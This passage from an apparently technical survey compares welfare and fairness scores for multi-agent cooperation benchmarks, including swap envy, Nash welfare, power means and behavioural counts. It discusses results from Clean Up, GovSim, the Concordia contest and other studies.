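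Hughes and colleagues brought the model into multi-agent learning in 2018 by using its utility as the training reward. They calculated it from running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, because agents earn rewards at different times. An agent that dislikes being ahead has a reason to help with the cleaning, and one that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine agents that take too much. However, they scored the trained groups with other measures, such as total reward, the Gini coefficient and the amount of waste cleaned.

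A designer could turn the model into a score by adding up everyone's utility:

$$\sum_i U_i = T - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|$$

If $\alpha + \beta = 1$, the score is the AI Economist's product of output and rescaled equality, so it isn't really new. In the first example, group S leads until $\alpha + \beta$ reaches about 1.78, and R leads after that.

Once $\alpha + \beta$ exceeds 1, an extra apple for the richest agent lowers the score. The score then rewards levelling down, which means making outcomes more equal by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Some of Hughes and colleagues' agents learned to do this in a small two-player game. One player started with twice as many apples as the other, who could press a button to remove the richer player's apples. Selfish agents never pressed the button, which brought no reward, but agents that disliked being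 behind did.

Return gaps also don't measure who did the work. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that inequity-averse agents may treat cooperators and defectors alike if they earned the same reward. It therefore scales each agent's reward by that agent's impact on the environment before comparing them.

### Changing places

Swap envy comes from the economics of fair division. In 1967 Duncan Foley proposed this test, quoted in *Fairness and externalities* (Velez, 2016): "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". If nobody wants to change, the division is equitable. In *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, Varian (1974) used a simpler version, in which people compare only their consumption with that of others. He called a division fair if it passes this test and is efficient.

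Velez defends the no-envy test partly because it never compares one person's utility with another's. A division that passes also gives everyone the same opportunities, in the sense that each person could pick from all the shares and still be happy with their own. For example, a manager's assignment of tasks and salaries to employees of the same rank would pass if nobody wanted to trade their task and salary for a colleague's.

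Which agent envies the other can depend on which of the two kinds of envy is measured. Suppose agent A gets 2 points per apple and eats 10, while agent B gets 1 point per apple and eats 12.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Points per apple | 2 | 1 |
| Apples eaten | 10 | 12 |
| Own return | 20 | 12 |
| Return with the other's apples | 24 | 10 |
| Return-gap envy | 0 | 8 |
| Swap envy | 4 | 0 |

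B has the lower return, but B would lose by swapping shares with A, and A would gain. If the agents split the same 22 apples equally, neither would want to swap, but the gap between their returns would grow from 8 to 11. If they equalized their returns instead, B would get twice as many apples as A, and A could double its return by swapping. Both kinds of envy, over returns and over shares, disappear only if neither agent eats any apples.

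Multiplying A's rewards by ten would put B 188 points behind, but A would still be the only agent that wanted to swap. A's swap envy would rise from 4 to 40, so a designer who doubts that the agents' reward units are comparable should count the agents that want to swap or measure the envy in apples. A's envy would stay at two apples however many points A gets for each one.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a real case of this kind in Clean Up, where they gave two of the five agents 2 points per apple. Under the training method that shared most evenly, the poorest agent got 224 points and the largest gap was roughly 200. But the agents ate nearly the same number of apples and cleaned nearly as much as each other in every run, so hardly any of them had a reason to swap.

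### Computing swap envy

The simplest way to compute swap envy is to apply one agent's reward function to another agent's recorded trajectory, the sequence of what that agent observed and did. If $u_i(\tau_j)$ is the return that agent $i$'s reward function gives for agent $j$'s trajectory, then $i$'s envy of $j$ is

$$E_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; u_i(\tau_j) - u_i(\tau_i)\big)$$

A benchmark can report the largest of these values or their average. If the agents are meant to take turns, the benchmark should average $u_i(\tau_j)$ and $u_i(\tau_i)$ over episodes before comparing them.

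Mohamed and colleagues estimate the same quantity, but use it for training. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do. The results, which they call self-referenced estimates, show what the agent would have earned in another's place. The ledger that led their Escape Room agents to share the lever uses these estimates to record each agent's average swap envy, which is how far it has been behind the others, averaged over past episodes.

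Their agents couldn't see one another's rewards, so they had to learn a model of them, and the model was sometimes poor. In Commons Harvest, the large penalty for being fined dominated what the model learned. A benchmark designer normally has the true reward functions and can use those instead.

This method needs care if an agent's reward depends on what others get. Suppose A also loses a point for every apple B eats. A's return is then 20 − 12 = 8. If the two swapped, A would eat 12 apples and B would eat 10, so A would get 24 − 10 = 14 and its envy would be 6. If a designer credited A with B's 12 apples but mistakenly left B's count at 12, A would get 24 − 12 = 12 and its envy would be only 4. Velez therefore prefers Foley's original test, in which people compare whole outcomes before and after the exchange.

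The other method is to rerun the episode with the roles exchanged. If each agent repeats the other's recorded moves, and the designer also repeats any chance events, the rerun is Foley's test. If A plays B's role in its own way, the result also depends on A's skill. A clumsy harvester might earn less in B's position than in its own, and so appear free of envy, even though it would have preferred B's apples.

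### Envy over many rounds

*Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki, 2025) studies how envy builds up when a recommendation system serves the same users round after round. Users who arrive early in a round try out options, and later users benefit from what the system has learned. The paper defines envy as the largest difference between two users' accumulated rewards. Because the users are identical, return-gap envy and swap envy are equal.

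The main example has two users and two options. Each option is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 that stays the same throughout the round. The first user gets option 1. The second user also gets option 1 if it turns out to be worth at least 0.5, and otherwise gets option 2. The expected value is 0.5 for the first user and 0.625 for the second, so going second is worth an extra 0.125 per round on average.

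How fast envy grows depends on who goes first. If the same user always does, the expected gap after 10,000 rounds is 1,250. If the order is random, the advantages partly cancel out, and envy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. For $N$ users and $T$ rounds, the expected value of the highest envy reached is at most

$$2\sqrt{\ln N \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Var}(\Delta^t)}$$

where $\Delta^t$ is the difference between two users' rewards in round $t$. In the example its variance is 1/12, so the limit after 10,000 rounds is about 48. If the system can nudge users so that those who have done better tend to arrive earlier, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that expected envy stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

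The same reasoning applies to the gap between agents' scores in two-agent Escape Room, where one agent gains 11 points on the other in each escape. After 100 episodes the gap is 1,100 if the same agent always pulls the lever, about 88 on average if the agents choose the puller at random, and 0 if they alternate. Per episode, the gaps are 11, 0.88 and 0, so the random pair looks slightly unfair only because the test was short. Chance makes a measured gap too large, just as it makes a measured minimum too small. In the earlier example, where each of two identical agents gets 0 or 10, the true gap is zero, but the average measured gap is 2.7 after four episodes and 0.6 after 80.

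Envy is harder to avoid when people value things differently. Ben-Porat and colleagues compare their work with that of Gerdus Benade and colleagues, who used swap envy to study items that arrive one at a time. If everyone values the items alike, giving each one to whoever has the least so far keeps envy to at most the value of one item. If people value them differently, even the best method can leave envy that grows roughly with the square root of the number of items.

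Removing all envy can also be wasteful. In the two-user example, the system can remove it by always giving both users the same option, but then it never uses what it learned from the first user. The total falls from 1.125 to 1 per round, and the second user loses reward without the first gaining any. Ben-Porat and colleagues tested a compromise in which the system tries the other option for the second user only if this can't push the gap above 1. The total is then at least 1.0625 per round, which keeps at least half of the extra reward.

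### Output and effort

A group that earns nothing has no envy of either kind. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, likewise note that you can always prevent envy when dividing goods by giving no one anything. A benchmark therefore has to report envy together with a measure of output. Varian's requirement that a fair division also be efficient is too strict for a benchmark, because most groups of trained agents fall short of the best possible outcome.

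The swap also has to include the work each agent did. In Escape Room it does, because pulling the lever subtracts a point from the agent's reward. In Clean Up, cleaning doesn't directly reduce reward, so 12 apples are worth the same whether or not the agent had to clean for them. Suppose A eats 12 apples and removes 30 pieces of waste, while B eats 10 and removes none. By reward alone, B envies A by 2. If the designer subtracts 0.1 for each piece of waste removed, A's outcome is worth 9 and B's is worth 10, so A envies B by 1. The envy reverses when the deduction passes about 0.067 per piece, and the rules of Clean Up don't specify a deduction.

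When agents compare their work as well as their rewards, an outcome that is both efficient and free of envy may not exist. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, attributes this result to Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. Suppose A cleans ten times as fast as B but dislikes the job more, so A would want 5 extra apples to do it and B would want only 3. An efficient group has A do the cleaning. If A gets fewer than 5 extra apples, it envies B, and if it gets more than 3, B envies it. Having B clean for 4 extra apples would prevent envy, but the group would harvest less.

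One response, also from Varian, is to ask whether B would be willing to put in the work it would need to match A's output. B is a slow cleaner, so it might well decline. This corresponds to the rerun in which an agent plays the other's role with its own skill. This test doesn't count differences that come from ability as envy, which suits a designer who thinks better cleaners deserve more apples, but not one who wants to know whether the agents shared what they produced.

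### The link to the Nash product

Measuring swap envy and maximising the Nash product lead to similar answers when a group has a fixed set of goods to divide. If the goods are divisible, like a cake, the division with the largest product of values leaves nobody envious. If they aren't, some envy may be unavoidable, as when two people both want a single painting. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the division with the largest product is then envy-free up to one good, meaning that anyone who envies another person would stop if they ignored one of that person's goods.

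To see why, suppose agent $i$ still envies agent $j$ after ignoring any one of $j$'s goods. Agent $i$ values its own goods at $V_i$ and $j$'s goods at $W$, and $j$ values its own goods at $V_j$. Of the goods that $j$ has and $i$ wants, take the one that costs $j$ the least for each unit of value that $i$ would gain. Say it is worth $a$ to $i$ and $b$ to $j$. Because it is the cheapest in this sense, $b/a$ is at most $V_j/W$. Because $i$ is still envious, $V_i + a$ is less than $W$. Therefore

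$$\frac{b}{V_j} \le \frac{a}{W} < \frac{a}{V_i + a}$$

The left side is the fraction of its value that $j$ loses if the good moves to $i$. The right side is the loss that would exactly cancel $i$'s percentage gain. The move therefore raises the product, so the product wasn't at its maximum.

A user of Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly, found that it had split five equally valuable goods among three people by giving one person three goods and the others one each. Dividing them 2, 2 and 1 gives the same total and the same minimum, so neither measure shows that the first division is worse. But the product of the three shares rises from 3 to 4, and the largest gap between any two people falls from two goods to one. Spliddit switched to maximizing the product in May 2016.

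*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) considers rules that maximise a continuous function of the agents' values that rises whenever any agent gains. It shows that, among these rules, only maximising the product guarantees a fixed limit on envy, whether the limit is one good or a hundred. The proof works even if all the goods are identical, like the 30 apples in the earlier example of two agents with different rewards. In that example, maximising the total gave one agent everything, and maximising the minimum gave a split of 10 and 20. With more apples, the gap between the agents' shares would grow without limit under both rules, while maximising the product would always give an equal split.

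There is an exception when all values are whole numbers, such as when agents only collect apples worth 1 each. For this case, Celine and colleagues mention another rule that leaves no envy beyond one good. It counts an agent's first point as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on, then adds up the results for all agents. On the first example, it scores Q at 14.7, S at 14.5 and R at 13.5, the same order as the Nash product. An agent with nothing adds zero to this score, whereas it would reduce the whole Nash product to zero.

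The guarantee for the product holds only if the items are goods, not chores, and each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items. *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare under Subadditive Valuations* (2024) notes that the guarantee fails when values are not additive, for example if a second copy of a tool is worth less than the first. If no division gives everyone something, the rule must first give something to as many agents as possible and then maximise the product among them.

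The theorem also applies only to the division with the largest product, whereas a benchmark compares groups that have produced different amounts. One group can have both a higher Nash score and more envy than another. Q has a higher Nash score than R, but if an apple is worth the same to every agent, Q's poorest agent would gain 15 apples by changing places with Q's richest, while nobody in R would gain by changing places.

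## The case against a single welfare score

Some researchers think a cooperation benchmark shouldn't reduce returns to one number. One group reports several measures separately, another counts cooperative acts instead of returns, and a third uses scores from many tests to infer which social skills an agent has.

### Several measures at once

Perolat and colleagues thought no single number was adequate, so they reported two further measures for Commons Harvest, sustainability and peace, alongside total reward and equality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, so it is low if they strip the orchard early. Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, excluding those sitting out after a hit from the beam.

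These measures moved separately during training. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, peace rose because the agents learned that hitting one another brought them nothing, while sustainability slowly fell. Sustainability then collapsed along with the total. When both recovered, after about 1,500 episodes, peace declined as the agents knocked one another out of the game. Someone who saw only the total would probably have wrongly attributed the recovery to restraint.

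Piatti and colleagues gave the same reason for reporting six measures in GovSim. They include survival rate (the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months) and over-usage (the percentage of harvesting decisions that take more than a sustainable amount). GPT-4o had the best result on all six, so it came first however the measures are weighted. Second place is less clear, because Claude 3 Opus kept the resource alive slightly longer than GPT-4-turbo (6.9 months against 6.6), but GPT-4-turbo's agents gained more, shared more equally and overused the resource less. With only 15 runs per model, these differences are well within the margin of error, so it seems right that reporting the measures separately leaves the two models unranked.

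### Counting cooperative acts

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine games, mostly from Melting Pot, to run much faster. They thought returns alone couldn't fully describe how agents behave, so they chose a behavioural measure for each game. They count the river tiles cleaned in Clean Up and the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. In Coop Mining they measure the gold mined, because extracting gold takes several agents, while a single agent can mine iron.

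Counting acts can show things that returns don't, such as whether the agent in group S with a return of 1 spent the episode cleaning. It also doesn't require the designer to decide whether an apple is worth the same to every agent.

The table compares these counts with returns for four kinds of training. Selfish agents learn from their own reward, and shared-reward agents learn from the group's. Under reward exchange, each agent keeps part of its reward and gives the rest to the others. Altruistic agents learn to favour the others' rewards over their own.

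| Game and measure | Selfish | Shared reward | Reward exchange | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: tiles cleaned | 9.3 | **109.5** | 106.7 | 99.1 |
| Clean Up: return | 0 | 970 | **1,780** | 1,411 |
| Commons Harvest (open map): apples left | 0.9 | 23.7 | 28.6 | **37.7** |
| Commons Harvest (open map): return | 67 | **420** | 393 | 255 |
| Coop Mining: gold mined | 298 | **522** | 204 | 483 |
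| Coop Mining: return | 446 | 726 | **741** | 648 |

In the first two games, the counts clearly separate selfish agents from the rest but are much less useful for ranking the others. The shared-reward group cleaned the most tiles in Clean Up but had a little over half the return of the reward-exchange group. In Commons Harvest, the altruistic agents left the most apples because they held back so that others could eat. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this measure stays high even if nobody picks anything. In Coop Mining, the reward-exchange group mined less gold than the selfish group but had the highest return.

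A count of cooperative acts measures effort, whether or not it helps anyone. Cleaning the river is useful only until it is clean enough for apples to grow, and leaving apples unpicked is useful only if somebody eats them later.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general behavioural score. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which a game master describes scenes to the agents and decides what happens when they act. Twenty-five teams entered agents in a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code and instructions they put around it.

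The contest had five settings. Friends chose a pub, fruit merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers varied the time, place and number of players, and hid the final test scenarios from the teams.

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent made up the majority and a few background agents joined them. This tested whether the copies could keep cooperating with one another and resist newcomers who didn't cooperate. In visitor mode, the submitted agent joined a majority of background agents and had to recognise and adapt to their way of cooperating.

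Ideally, the designers would decide beforehand which strategies in a scenario are cooperative. The score would then be the proportion of agents who play jointly cooperative strategies. If four out of five workers joined a strike, for example, the score might be 0.8 regardless of what anyone earned. Smith and colleagues say this avoids many well-known problems with comparing welfare between individuals.

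The contest itself scored agents on their individual returns instead. A language model gave each agent a number based on how events had turned out for that agent. Smith and colleagues justify this by saying they designed the scenarios so that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well for themselves. If that were always true, an agent's return would be a good guide to how cooperative it was.

It is doubtful that a high return always reflected cooperation. A worker who stays on the job during a successful strike earns wages and also gets the raise that the strikers win. Some of the contest's final scenarios included uncooperative background agents, and others offered chances to exploit irrational behaviour, so a high return could come from good self-defence or from taking advantage of others. The contest's measure was close to Melting Pot's focal return, and it left open how much the other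 players' losses should count.

### Ranking the entrants

Raw scores weren't comparable between scenarios, so the organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings. An agent's rating rises when it outscores a rival and falls when the rival outscores it, and unexpected results change the ratings more. In the first phase, the top agent had a rating of 1588 and a baseline called the rational agent had 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 111 points means the higher-rated agent should come out ahead about 65 per cent of the time. Elo doesn't depend on the units of the scores, but it ignores how large each win was.

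Smith and colleagues tried other ways of combining the same results. Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats in head-to-head comparisons. Ranked pairs orders the agents by starting with the most decisive of those wins. The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played a final against one another and the baseline.

| Agent | Elo, first phase | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Elo, final |
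|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | **1** | **1** | **joint 1** | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 6 | **joint 1** | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | joint 2 | 8 | **1** |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | joint 14 | 14 | 5 |

The top three varied by method in Smith and colleagues' tables, although they write that it was the same under every method. The agent that won the final ranked from joint second to eighth in the first phase, depending on the method. The first-phase leader finished last in the final, behind the baseline, so its rank depended heavily on who else was playing. Some entrants complained that Elo ratings didn't always match intuitive ideas of cooperation.

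A benchmark that scores behaviour instead of welfare still has to combine results from many scenarios. The choice of formula can affect the ranking, just as it does when the designer combines several agents' returns.

### Inferring abilities from scores

The ability profiles that Tešić and colleagues inferred for the Melting Pot contest avoid a single ranking. The organisers had labelled the 51 test scenarios with 16 social skills. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate labels and any that weren't associated with lower scores, reasoning that needing a skill should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: adapting to newcomers, visiting an unfamiliar group, acting under time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

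Their model gives an entry an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each skill $j$, and a base rate $\rho$ that applies wherever a skill isn't needed. Its expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario requires skill } j \\ \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5. Its expected score is $0.95^7 = 0.70$ in a scenario with no labels and $0.95^6 \times 0.5 = 0.37$ in one that requires only reciprocity. The researchers infer the abilities that best explain the observed scores.

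The profiles show that some of the contest's low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions than some high-scoring ones. The ranking did not reflect these differences, which would matter to a developer who needs an agent to fit in with an existing group.

However, the estimates are only as reliable as the scenario labels. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred in the same scenarios, so the method cannot distinguish an entry's ability to handle one from its ability to handle the others. It also estimates ability from focal returns, so an agent that profits by exploiting trusting partners in a scenario labelled "reciprocity" will appear to be good at reciprocity.

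### Who decides what counts?

Behavioural measures require someone to decide in advance which acts are cooperative, and researchers disagree about punishment in particular. Perolat and colleagues' peace measure falls whenever one agent hits another and puts it in time-out, even though these time-outs helped preserve the orchard. Smith and colleagues treat discouraging antisocial behaviour as a cooperative skill, and found that the lowest-scoring agents were weak at it. An agent that fines a neighbour for overharvesting could therefore lose points on one benchmark and gain them on another.

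Reporting several measures side by side also doesn't determine which agent should top a leaderboard. Researchers often respond by combining the measures into a composite score, which brings back a single aggregate. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses GovSim to test how agents behave when their instructions state whether they like or trust one another. It adopts five of the original measures but bases its main comparisons on a weighted average, with weights of 2/8 each for survival time, survival rate and avoiding over-usage, and 1/8 each for total gain and equality. Shen and colleagues gave the larger weights to the measures that directly concern sustainability.

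The next table applies this formula to Piatti and colleagues' 2024 results, with each measure scaled from 0 to 100, and compares it with a plain average of the five measures.

| Model | Weights of Shen and colleagues | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | **63.3** | 64.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 63.0 | **65.0** |
| Llama-3-8B | **31.3** | 32.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 30.8 | **35.4** |

Both pairs change places. The two Llama models used up the resource in the first month of every run and gained 20 units per agent, so the weights only determine whether equality or restraint counts more in a group that has already failed. The models still score over 30 because the formula gives credit for equality and restraint. Survival rate and survival time also overlap, so half of the weight goes to how long the resource lasts.

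The stated weights can be misleading too. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, compared sets of written rules for six language-model agents that gather materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. After 40 turns, the society's score is

$$\max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

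where $P$ is the proportion of the projects completed, $V$ the proportion of agents still alive and $C$ the frequency of aggressive acts.

Kumar and colleagues' welfare score has three terms, but it ranked three of their four rule sets almost entirely by productivity. The survival term, which they say reflects Rawls's concern for the worst-off, added the same 0.1 to each of those three scores. The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so at most a third can survive, and all three rule sets reached that maximum. They scored 0.249, 0.332 and 0.556, in the same order as their productivity of 30, 51 and 91 per cent. The penalty for aggression would need to be almost six times as large to reverse the order of the lower two.

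### Matching the score to the application

A designer with a particular use in mind doesn't need a number that describes everything about a group, though Perolat and colleagues may be right that no such number exists. Endriss and Maudet suggest egalitarian principles for their example of satellite owners. For their online traders, it may be enough that no further deal could help one agent without hurting another. They also discuss elitist societies, in which only the most successful agent counts. This would suit agents searching separately for a solution that only one of them has to find.

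They also describe Lorenz domination, a compromise between the total and the minimum. It compares the groups' running totals, counted from the poorest agent upwards. One group dominates another if its running total is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. In the running example, R is highest and S lowest at the first step, but the order is reversed at every later step. No group dominates another, so a designer who wants a winner has to make a further choice.

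### Reporting the whole range

People use general-purpose leaderboards for many different applications. A leaderboard could show how the ranking changes across the power means, from the average to the minimum, instead of using one aggregate for every application.

| Exponent $p$ | S | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **37.8** | 22.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | **30.8** | 22.1 | 16 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 18.8 | **21.8** | 16 |
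| −1 | 3.8 | **21.1** | 16 |
| −5 | 1.3 | **18.6** | 16 |
| −30 | 1.0 | 15.7 | **16** |

The lead passes from S to Q at an exponent between 0.11 and 0.12, and from Q to R at about −21. S drops from second place to last at about −0.11, so just above and below Nash welfare the order of the three groups changes twice. At very low exponents, Q's score is close to $15 \times 4^{-1/p}$, which equals 16 when

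$$p = -\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(16/15)} \approx -21.5$$

The exponents are hard to interpret directly, and a range that looks long isn't a good reason to choose Q. If one agent has half as many apples as another, an extra apple counts $2^{1-p}$ times as much when it goes to the agent with fewer. S wins for anyone who would count it less than about 1.85 times as much, and R wins only for someone who would count it several million times as much. Readers can choose between those positions without knowing what a power mean is.

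Kim and colleagues point out that a small change in the exponent can make a very different policy the best one. Their method finds a short list of policies such that, at every exponent up to 1, at least one achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. For a health programme choosing whom to contact on a limited budget, three policies were enough to guarantee 60 per cent. In the running example, a list that leaves out R and contains only S and Q still guarantees almost 94 per cent of the best group's score, because Q's score is always at least 15/16 of R's.

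The sweep has the same trouble with zeros and negative returns as the Nash product. A single zero makes a group's score zero at every exponent of 0 or below, and negative returns require an added constant. The sweep also uses only returns, so a leaderboard would need a separate measure to show who cleaned the river.

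## Does the choice change which agents look cooperative?

The invented returns of groups S, Q and R make it easy for the scoring rules to give different results. With trained agents, the results sometimes differ just as sharply and sometimes hardly at all. They differ most clearly in Clean Up and agree most clearly in two-player games written for language models.

### Ten ways to train agents for Clean Up

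Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents on a map of 25 by 18 squares, with 1,000 steps per episode. Each agent learned separately with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Selfish agents were rewarded only for their own apples. The rest had one of three social preferences. Benevolent agents gained reward when the others' average outcome rose, mixed agents weighed their own outcome and the others' in a fixed ratio, and inequity-averse agents lost reward for being ahead or behind.

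Some agents with a social preference saw the others' true rewards, and the rest estimated what they themselves would have earned in the others' place. In some groups these estimates changed the agent's reward, and in other groups they changed only how much credit the agent gave each of its actions.

Counting the selfish agents, this makes ten training methods. Results depend heavily on settings such as the strength of the preference, so the researchers tried 108 settings on three random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a training run). They then retrained the best settings from scratch on eight new seeds, because a setting can do well by luck on the seeds used to choose it. The table shows averages over the eight new runs for the settings chosen for their total. Nash welfare uses the smoothed formula, which adds 1 to each return.

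| Preference | Information about others | Total | Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | True rewards | **1,530** | 70 (8th) | 0 (joint last) |
| Benevolent | Estimates change the reward | 1,512 | 85 (6th) | 0 (joint last) |
| Mixed | True rewards | 1,405 | 65 (9th) | 5.3 (7th) |
| Mixed | Estimates change the reward | 1,357 | 72 (7th) | 0 (joint last) |
| Inequity-averse | Estimates change the reward | 1,353 | **270** (1st) | **252** (1st) |
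| Benevolent | Estimates change the credit | 1,286 | 214 (2nd) | 83 (4th) |
| Mixed | Estimates change the credit | 1,205 | 210 (3rd) | 84 (3rd) |
| Inequity-averse | True rewards | 964 | 178 (4th) | 96 (2nd) |
| Inequity-averse | Estimates change the credit | 590 | 102 (5th) | 40 (5th) |
| Selfish | None | 248 | 37 (10th) | 5.4 (6th) |

The most productive group harvested 1,530 apples but left its poorest agent with nothing, and it ranks eighth on Nash welfare. The group with the highest Nash welfare harvested 1,353 apples and left its poorest agent with 252. The total and Nash welfare rank 23 of the 45 pairs of methods differently, so knowing which of two methods has the higher total barely helps predict which has the higher Nash welfare. Nash welfare and the minimum rank only 10 pairs differently.

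The minimum even ranks the selfish agents just above the most productive group, with a score of 5.4 apples against zero, although the selfish agents harvested only about a sixth as much. Nash welfare ranks the selfish agents last, but only because of the added 1. Without it, the most productive group would score zero in every run and rank below the selfish agents.

Eight runs aren't enough to settle every ranking in the table. The 95 per cent intervals for the two leading groups' totals overlap, at 1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93, so the total doesn't clearly separate them, though Nash welfare and the minimum do. In some of the reversals, the total and the other two measures each clearly separate the groups, but in opposite directions. The inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards harvested far fewer apples than the benevolent ones that did, 964 ± 107, but their Nash welfare and minimum are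 far higher.

### Eaters and cleaners

The reversals come from how the agents divided the work. In the most productive group, two agents did nearly all the cleaning, while the richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Mohamed and colleagues broke down the cleaning by agent for nine methods with social preferences, two of which are variants of methods in the table. In eight of the nine, the two poorest agents did between 71 and 100 per cent of the cleaning. The roles formed early and lasted. Where the poorest agent ended with almost nothing, its return stopped rising within the first two million of five million training steps.

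The group with the highest Nash welfare was the exception. Each of its agents ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split. The group's Nash welfare of 270 equals its average return per agent, which happens only when the returns are nearly equal.

These agents' estimates count the apples another agent has already eaten and those it can expect to get from its current position. Without the expected apples, a cleaner looks far behind even when apples are about to grow for it, and an agent that dislikes being ahead may stop eating. Including them doubled the group's harvest. Agents that saw true rewards and strongly disliked being ahead harvested nothing on any of the tuning seeds. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that these agents misjudged cleaners as far behind, but did not test this explanation directly.

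Total harvest and Nash welfare mostly agree for weaker groups. Across the tuning runs, both rose until the harvest reached about 1,000 apples, because a group that harvests almost nothing has little to share. Above that, some settings raised both, while others raised the harvest but lowered Nash welfare. The choice of score therefore matters most when comparing agents that are already good at the game.

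The score can also affect which version of an agent a developer enters. For 16 of 21 training methods, tuning for the total and tuning for Nash welfare led to the same setting. For the other five, three seeds weren't always enough to choose reliably. For example, with mixed agents and true rewards, the setting chosen for Nash welfare harvested 1,710 apples, more than any group in the table, but its Nash welfare was 61, slightly below the 65 for the setting chosen for its total.

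### Smaller groups

The study also reports each agent's average return for groups of three, so more of the scores can be compared. The Gini-adjusted total and the largest gap in this table are calculated from those returns.

| Preference and information | Total | Gini-adjusted total | Nash welfare | Minimum | Largest gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | **1,010** | 620 | 62 | 0 | 585 |
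| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 820 | **723** | **265** | **216** | 145 |
| Mixed, estimates change the credit | 807 | 692 | 259 | 196 | 173 |
| Benevolent, estimates change the credit | 768 | 660 | 246 | 173 | 162 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates change the credit | 689 | 656 | 229 | 209 | **48** |
| Inequity-averse, estimates change the reward | 664 | 573 | 211 | 160 | 136 |
| Selfish | 373 | 291 | 105 | 48 | 124 |

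Nearly all the disagreement between the scores comes from the first group, in which two agents ate everything. It ranks first on the total, fifth on the Gini-adjusted total and last on the other three scores. Without it, the total, the Gini-adjusted total and Nash welfare put the other six groups in the same order. The minimum moves only one group, from fourth to second. The largest gap differs most from the other scores, ranking the selfish agents second because none of them earned much.

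Changing the test conditions can matter as much as changing the score. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards led on Nash welfare in groups of three, but in groups of seven they scored 41, close to the selfish agents' 34. In groups of five, the leader on Nash welfare harvested nothing when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, unless it had a memory. These failures would show up under any of the scores.

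Total and Nash welfare also ranked agents differently when the agents had a limited view and a memory. Benevolent agents that saw true rewards harvested 2,196 apples but left their poorest agent with nothing. Those that used estimates to adjust credit harvested 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of any group in this setting.

### Tax policies

*The AI Economist* reports a different kind of reversal, in which two baseline tax policies in its simulated economy swap ranks when the objective changes from equality times productivity to what the researchers call utilitarian welfare. Unlike the plain total, this second objective weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income, so an agent that earns a tenth as much as another counts ten times as much. Both scores therefore favour the poor, and the reversal is between tax policies rather than agents. It is good evidence that the details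 of a score matter, but weak evidence about the plain total.

### Agreement in two-player games

*GT-HarmBench* suggests the opposite. It has 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each based on one of six two-player games. In one scenario, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 each advised both sides separately. A model succeeds in a scenario if its two choices lead to the outcome with the highest welfare.

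The total, the minimum and the Nash product give the same best outcome in 90 per cent of the scenarios and differ only in Chicken. They agree largely because the games are symmetric, meaning the two players face the same choices and the same ranking of outcomes. When both players make the same choice in such a game, they usually get equal payoffs, and all three rules rank such outcomes in the same order.

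Four of the six games have an outcome that both players prefer to any failure to coordinate, so no sensible rule would choose a failure. In one of the four, Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different options. Its two coordinated outcomes are mirror images, so each rule rates them equally.

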